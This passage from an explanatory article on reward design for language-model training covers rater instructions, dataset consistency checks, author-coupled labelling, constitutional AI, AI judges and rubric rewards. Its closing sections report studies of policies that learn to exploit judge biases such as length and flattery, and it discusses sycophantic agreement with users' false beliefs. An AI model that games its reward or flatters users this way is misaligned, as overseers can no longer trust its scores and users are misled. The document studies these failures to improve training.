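| Teach raters to calculate it | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then collect labels in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
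| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing raters the numbers had a strong effect, but to do this a developer would need to know the correct reward already. Training raters is more practical, and it brought labels closer to the intended reading in three of four cases. In one of those three, the learned reward still got worse. The researchers think those labels did not contain enough information to recover the reward. In the fourth case, the learned reward improved although the labels had not moved. The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from performance curves, so chance may explain some of these differences.

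The teaching may have tired people. Those who learned to calculate regret before switching to a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned partial return. There was also less room for improvement from teaching regret, because raters without special training already judged more by regret than by partial return.

Rewording the question is the easiest change to copy. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of which path people preferred moved labels slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make raters count luck as well as decisions, but the labels moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

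Even in a simple game, then, people may not read a question as intended. A developer could ask raters which response shows better business judgement, but would have to test whether this stopped them from rewarding encouragement. Telling raters what the labels are for may also change how they label. The paper cites experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. That would help a developer who wants a standard for the assistant's role, but hinder one who wants to know what people ordinarily favour.

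### Building checks into the dataset

Ghafouri and colleagues propose designing datasets so that unreliable labels can be found later. Their checks suit a target that should stay the same when irrelevant details change:

| Addition to the task | What a failure suggests | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| The same item in a later session | The rater has no view | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
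| The same item in different words | The wording shaped the preference | Improve the question |
| Responses in random order | The rater is taking shortcuts | Fix the task or screen raters |

They also recommend asking several questions about the same value, which can help show whether raters interpret it differently.

Measuring each rater's consistency takes many more repeated items than measuring the overall rate. Suppose 500 of a project's 10,000 ratings are repeats, and raters give the same answer 68% of the time. The developer could estimate the overall rate to within about 4 percentage points. But if 40 raters share the work, each answers only 12 or 13 repeats, and the margin for one person is about 26 points, too wide to distinguish a typical rater from someone tossing a coin. Screening raters by their characteristics wouldn't solve this, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic,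 ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

Another possible change is to let raters say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the answers. HelpSteer2-Preference instead made raters choose, to discourage them from staying neutral. Its guidelines also told them to prefer the shorter response when the two were otherwise tied. A rater with no preference would then label the shorter response as better, and would do so every time the comparison was repeated. The forced choice may well have made other raters look more closely, but the study had no group that was allowed to call a tie, so its effect is unknown.

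### Should the person who asks also judge?

PRISM participants and Arena users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it increases sycophancy, but this remains untested. The remedy would be to have someone other than the person who wrote the prompt label the responses.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a rater chooses between a response that agrees and one that corrects it. People who hold the belief choose the agreeing response 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If the user is the rater, the chance of choosing agreement is 80%. If the rater is a stranger and one person in five holds the belief, the chance is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, so the reward model learns to score the correction higher. If seven in ten people hold the belief, the chance is still 65%. Having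 strangers rate the responses should therefore help more when the mistake is less common. It may not help at all where raters favour agreement out of kindness.

An experiment could assign each pair of responses at random to the prompt's author or to a stranger and compare how often the two groups choose the response that agrees with a false claim. It should also include ordinary requests, since a stranger may not know what the author needed. On the disposition account, the target is what users favour. Where strangers' labels differ from authors' labels, they might then be further from the target, because a stranger can only guess what the author favours.

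### Written principles and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI supervision, to avoid raters' biases. Anthropic introduced an influential method of this kind, constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, and a language model picks which of two responses better fits a principle. Developers then train a reward model on these labels as they would on human ones. In Anthropic's original version, the AI labeled responses for harmlessness, while people still labeled them for helpfulness.

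The target is now a text and an interpretation of it. The principle "choose the more honest response" favours the warning to the baker only if the AI judge counts leaving out the $4 loss as dishonest. The role-standard account fits this method well, but the disposition account fits it poorly unless the AI judge accurately predicts what people would choose.

*Collective Constitutional AI* took its principles from the public and reported lower social bias, but that result doesn't show whether the AI judge applied the principles as the public meant them. A developer could check by asking people who supported a principle to apply it to some pairs, then comparing their choices with the judge's. Writing principles also doesn't remove the difficulty of finding out what people think. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that constitutional AI and AI judges still depend on human judgements, and people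 can endorse a principle without having a settled view of it.

An AI judge can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-3.5 matched the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, and a fourth person matched it 62.7% of the time. An AI judge is therefore a plausible replacement for human raters if the target is the choice they usually make, though it may also favor flattering responses as they do. AI judges have their own weaknesses too, such as changing their verdict when the order of the responses is switched or, in Wu's experiment, when a user pushes back.

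### A checklist for each prompt

Rubric rewards make the written standard more specific. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, each prompt has its own checklist of 7 to 20 criteria, and an AI judge decides whether a response meets each one. In the simplest version:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. A short rubric for the baker's prompt might look like this:

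| Criterion | Weight | Warning | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that each box loses $4 | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests raising the price or cutting costs | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Encourages the user | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids recommending growth before fixing the loss | 0.9 | Met | Not met |

The warning scores 2.6 / 2.9, or about 0.90, and the praise scores 0.3 / 2.9, or about 0.10. But if the rubric's writer had overlooked the cost table, the rubric might have criteria only for encouragement and ideas for attracting subscribers, and the praise would get full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of this kind of failure, where poor responses get the full reward under rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the prompt.

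Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The reference answers they used came from experts or stronger models.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
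| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, using a reference answer | 35.9% |

Simply giving the judge a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from better information rather than the checklist format. In a separate comparison, a generic checklist did worse than checklists written for each prompt.

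HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A model trained on science rubrics also did up to 7% better, in relative terms, on difficult multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the gains were partly real.

In a more direct test of the judges, Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a worse version of each, and asked AI judges to score both. Rubrics helped judges of every size give the approved answer the higher score, and helped small judges most. This is better evidence that the scores track medical quality, but only for the kinds of flaw the researchers introduced, and a policy in training may produce other kinds.

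Rubrics can be useful even where an automatic check exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise bad reasoning when the final answer happens to be right. The target there is sound reasoning, which checking only the answer does not measure.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the text or because the text omits something important. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's side of the problem with a simple formula:

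judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The biases include favouring long answers, flattery, and assurances that the answer is good. Noise tends to average out over many scores, but a policy can raise its reward by learning to exploit the biases.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more advanced models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for that all three panel models rejected.

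With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. A test before training would have made the weak judge look much safer, because it agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly gave credit on only 10%. But training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so undeserved credit made up a growing share of the policy's gains.

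The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes the judge gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, such as when it suggested cutting costs but the rubric also required the size of the loss. Sometimes the judge credited a claim that the response never made, such as reading "keep an eye on your margins" as a statement that each box loses $4. In other cases, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

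Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without the panel, when training stops helping. They had the policy write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This likelihood closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). In training with the weak judge, it stopped rising partway through, while that judge's scores kept going up. But the panel's scores also depend on the rubric, so the method can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

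To look for such gaps, the researchers compared judges who used the rubrics with judges who did not. Even when the model had been trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while those without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content, and none had a negatively weighted criterion. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion and a 50% chance of adding a mistake that no criterion covers. Adding it raises the expected reward, even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly. This resembles rater error in human labelling.

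Mahmoud and colleagues offer only correlational evidence that rewarding completeness caused the decline. The judges without rubrics were also language models and may have their own biases. Doctors could help settle which judges were right by comparing the answers without using a rubric and checking each claim.
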